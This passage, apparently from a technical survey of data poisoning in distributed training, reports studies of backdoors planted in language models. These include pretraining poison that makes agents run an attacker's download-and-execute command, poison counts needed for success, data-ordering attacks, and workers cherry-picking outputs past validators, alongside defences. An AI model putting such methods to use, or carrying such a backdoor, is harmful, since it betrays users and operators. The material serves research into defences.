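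Worker momentum averages out most of this extra noise, but it does not help if the poison makes workers differ permanently. Suppose the honest workers collect their own data, with $G^2 = 0.3$ and $B = 0$, and the attacker adds samples with gradients of length 50 until they make up 1% of each worker's dataset. The samples push the gradients of ten workers in one direction and those of the other ten in the opposite direction. Each worker's gradient shifts by 0.5, while their average stays almost the same. If the shifts are unrelated to the existing differences, $G^2$ rises to about 0.54, and the trimmed mean's error floor with exact gradients, $\kappa G^2$, rises from 0.8 to 1.45.

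An operator who estimates $G^2$ from the poisoned data gets a valid but weaker guarantee, while an estimate from an earlier trial on clean data may no longer be a valid bound. Clipping each sample's gradient to a length of at most 5 would limit the shift in this example to 0.05 and the addition to $G^2$ to 0.0025, though it can bias the gradients of honest samples.

### Why a backdoor leaves the clean gradient unchanged

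The poison in the examples so far increases the clean loss, but a backdoor need not affect it. For example, a model with parameters $x_1$ and $x_2$ might predict $x_1 z + x_2 s$, where $z$ is an ordinary input and $s$ is 1 if the attacker's trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean inputs never contain the trigger, so the clean loss does not depend on $x_2$. If $x_1$ is optimal, the clean gradient is zero for every value of $x_2$.

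Now suppose the attacker adds poisoned samples with $z = 0$, $s = 1$ and a target output of 10, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 0.05 and one sample per step, each poisoned sample moves $x_2$ by 5% of its remaining distance to 10. Clean samples don't change $x_2$, so 100 poisoned samples move it from 0 to 9.94 however many clean samples the corpus contains. The theorem for the poisoned loss helps the attacker, because that loss is stationary only where $x_2 = 10$.

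A real network uses most of the same parameters for clean and triggered inputs, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs therefore has to be found by experiment.

### From one dishonest worker to 250 documents

Early attacks of this kind used a dishonest worker. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier with ten workers, one of which tried to make the shared model label a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The dishonest worker computed an update towards that goal and multiplied it by ten to cancel the effect of averaging. After three rounds, the shared model was highly confident in the wrong label, and it still converged to good accuracy on validation data. A server could have detected this simple version by testing each update's accuracy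 or comparing the updates statistically, but a refined version evaded both checks in almost all rounds.

The attack also succeeded when the server used Krum or the coordinate-wise median. The picture carried no trigger, so this was not strictly a backdoor, but one wrong label among thousands, like a backdoor, hardly changes the average loss. The attack failed when the dishonest worker only trained on false labels and did not multiply its update before sending it. Poison in a shared corpus does not need this multiplication, because it affects all workers' updates.

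The largest study of poisoned pretraining data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds, which made 72 models.

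Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. For this share and a poison gradient of length 5, the formula for the shared corpus gives a clean gradient of length 0.000008, which is far too small for any convergence bound to matter.

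In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many were packed into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

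Both pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested were simple, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the language switch. They did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur naturally on a victim's machine.

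When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the backdoor survived. Each agent had 32 attempts per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. Averaged over three training runs, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string as the trigger, the largest model averaged only 10.5%, although one run reached 20%. On clean prompts, at most 0.06% of attempts produced the command, and the poisoned models' benchmark scores after pretraining were within one point of the unpoisoned models' scores. The most effective poison described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Sample conversations that showed the behaviour directly reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger on the largest model.

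*SilentCall* examined a similar threat in fine-tuning, where a poisoned agent makes hidden calls to software tools. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. The number of examples that an attacker needs differs greatly between these studies:

| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
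| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Succeeded at all sizes |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 | Never installed |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 or more | Often installed |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Attacker's command | About 500,000 | 20% of prompts |

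The last two rows describe the 4-billion-parameter model after post-training, with one random seed each. In the *SilentCall* runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples were not enough even when they made up nearly half of the data, so success in that setting depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of the same size throughout, so their results cannot show whether the number or the share mattered. A few hundred documents are enough for a simple backdoor before post-training, but nobody has shown that so few are enough for a complex backdoor that survives post-training.

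The effect of model size is also unsettled. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how poison inserted through public online discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, but for a triggered command rather than a general preference.

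### Attacks that change only the order

An attacker who controls the order in which workers read the data may be able to invalidate a convergence guarantee without adding any data. The proofs assume that each gradient is unbiased given all earlier steps, which holds if workers draw samples at random. A fixed order can violate this assumption even when the data is clean.

Suppose the corpus contains 500 samples equal to $+1$ and 500 equal to $-1$, and the loss on a sample $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x - z)^2$. The average loss has its minimum at 0 and its gradient is $x$. Each step uses one sample and a step size of 0.05. With random sampling, $x$ stays near 0, and the squared gradient averages about 0.026 in the long run. If every pass instead starts with all the $+1$ samples and ends with all the $-1$ samples, $x$ moves almost to $+1$ and then almost to $-1$, so the final model is always close to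 $-1$. The squared gradient then averages 0.92, compared with 0.05 for the noise term in the theorem, $\gamma L\sigma^2$.

If all workers read from the same stream, their gradients point the same way in nearly every round, so a robust rule has nothing to reject. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports tests in which an attacker fed neural networks their training examples in rising, falling or oscillating order. Accuracy fell by anywhere from under 2 to about 80 percentage points, depending on the task, the batch size and the order.

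The defence takes little work if the operator controls the machine that assigns samples. Once the corpus is final, that machine should shuffle it with random numbers that the attacker can neither predict nor influence. A step size small enough that the model barely changes during one pass would also help, but it slows training.

### Training on data that untrusted workers generate

In reinforcement learning for language models, workers may generate the training data. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way on machines around the world. Inference workers use the current model to write responses to problems, validators check the responses, and separate training workers compute updates from the responses that pass. The inference workers supply most of the computing power but never send gradients, so an aggregation rule applied to the training workers' gradients does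 not protect against them.

Protection depends instead on the validators, which use a method called TOPLOC to check whether a worker ran the computation it claims. TOPLOC compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal computation, which is much faster than generating a response. A worker that substitutes a model needing less compute or invents text should fail the check.

A check of this kind does not by itself prevent a worker from choosing which of the model's responses to submit. Suppose the model answers a problem in one of two styles with equal probability, and a dishonest worker prefers the first. The worker generates four responses and submits one in the first style if there is one. It succeeds 94% of the time, and every response it submits is a genuine output of the model. To prevent this, the system has to fix in advance which problems each worker receives and which random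 numbers it uses, and the validators have to check both.

In *INTELLECT-2*, workers also write some responses with an older model version, because the system sends out new versions while generation and training continue. An operator therefore has to set a maximum age for responses. The system that *DORA* examined set it at 3 updates. The validators must also establish which version produced each response, or a worker could submit old responses as new.

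### Limiting the influence of each sample

The remaining defences limit the effect of a given number of poisoned samples, whichever workers read them. Bouaziz and colleagues say that defences against data poisoning generally rely on strong assumptions, such as access to clean data, a convex loss or the ability to train a very large number of models. They recommend combining several imperfect defences.

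The closest relative of a Byzantine theorem applies a robust rule to the samples inside each worker. Farhadkhani and colleagues let every worker compute a separate gradient for each of its $m$ data points and send the trimmed mean of these gradients. If up to $p$ points per worker are corrupt and the loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the final loss exceeds its minimum by the order of

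$$\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac{p}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

and no algorithm can guarantee a better order. They conclude that poison concentrated in a few workers is worse than the same share spread over all of them, because workers' data often differ strongly in practice. But the formula gives the opposite order if $\sigma^2$ is larger than $G^2$, as in the running example with $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $G^2 = 0.3$.

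With $L = \mu = 1$, 1% of each worker's points corrupt and no Byzantine workers, the paper's full bound is about 0.25 after many rounds. The argument with two indistinguishable situations shows that no algorithm can guarantee less than 0.005. Adding 5 Byzantine workers raises the bound to 2.2, above the initial loss gap of 2, even if all honest workers hold the same data. The result covers attacks that try to raise the average loss, but not backdoors, which the paper leaves to future work.

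Lee and colleagues suggest applying their filter to the gradients of individual samples when a single organisation trains the model. They observed that poisoned samples often produce much longer gradients than clean ones, and the filter worked well in their tests of this setting. However, storing a separate gradient for each sample takes about 4 terabytes for a model with a billion parameters and a batch of 1,000 samples, at 4 bytes per number.

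A second approach is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. The operator assigns each sample to one part according to its content, so adding a sample changes only one model. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models choose one label for an input and 200 choose the runner-up. Each added sample can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap of 500 by at most 2. If the attacker added fewer than 250 samples, the result is the same as it would be without them. This guarantee applies to one prediction at a time, and it also holds for inputs that contain a trigger.

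Byzantine workers can also reduce this gap. If each of the 25 workers trains 40 of the models, 5 Byzantine workers control 200 votes and can narrow the gap by 400. The remaining gap of 100 protects against fewer than 50 poisoned samples.

The drawback is that each model trains on only a thousandth of the data. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The system also has to run all 1,000 models for every prediction.

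Certified training bounds limit how far the parameters could move if an attacker replaced up to $k$ samples. They are computed step by step, without training many models. If all the models within that range give the same answer for an input, the attacker cannot change that answer. For a smooth convex loss where no sample's gradient is longer than $C$, replacing $k$ samples moves the parameters by at most $2\gamma Ck/m$ in one pass with step size $\gamma$ and batches of $m$ samples. With $\gamma = 0.05$, $C = 5$ and $m = 100$, ten replaced samples can move them by at most 0.05.

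Neural networks are harder to certify because a small early difference between two models can grow. If we know only that the loss is $L$-smooth with $L = 1$, each step may enlarge the difference by a factor of 1.05. After 1,000 steps, the range could be more than $10^{21}$ times as wide, so the certificate would be useless. More detailed tracking can give narrower ranges, but it requires at least an upper and a lower limit for every parameter.

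Training is $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$-differentially private if changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$. The outcome can be any property of the trained model, such as having a backdoor. Applying the definition $k$ times gives a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}}$ for $k$ samples. With $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 1$ and $k = 10$, this is about 22,000. If training on clean data had a one in a million chance of producing a certain backdoor, ten poisoned samples could raise the chance to as much as 2.2%. With 14 samples, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

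To achieve this privacy, workers usually clip each sample's gradient to a maximum length and add random noise. Suppose they clip gradients to length 1, average 1,000 of them and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every coordinate. The noise adds 1 to $\sigma^2$ for a model with a million parameters and 1,000 for a model with a billion. This extra variance makes robust aggregation harder if some workers are also Byzantine. Such training also typically allows a small extra probability of failure. An allowance of one in a million for one sample grows to about 8% for ten samples at $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 1$.

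The next table shows how each guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned samples grows. The training bound uses the convex example above, and the privacy columns leave out the extra probability of failure.

| Poisoned samples | Vote gap must exceed | Parameters move by at most | Privacy factor, $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 1$ | Privacy factor, $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}} = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
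| 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | $10^{43}$ | 2.7 |
| 250 | 500 | 1.25 | $10^{108}$ | 12 |

Against 250 poisoned samples, which were enough for a simple backdoor in pretraining, differential privacy gives a useful limit only if $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ is very small. Reducing $\varepsilon_{\text{DP}}$ from 1 to 0.01 takes roughly a hundred times as much noise. All of these guarantees also assume that the machines that split the data, clip the gradients and add the noise do so correctly, so a separate defence is needed against a Byzantine worker that skips these steps.
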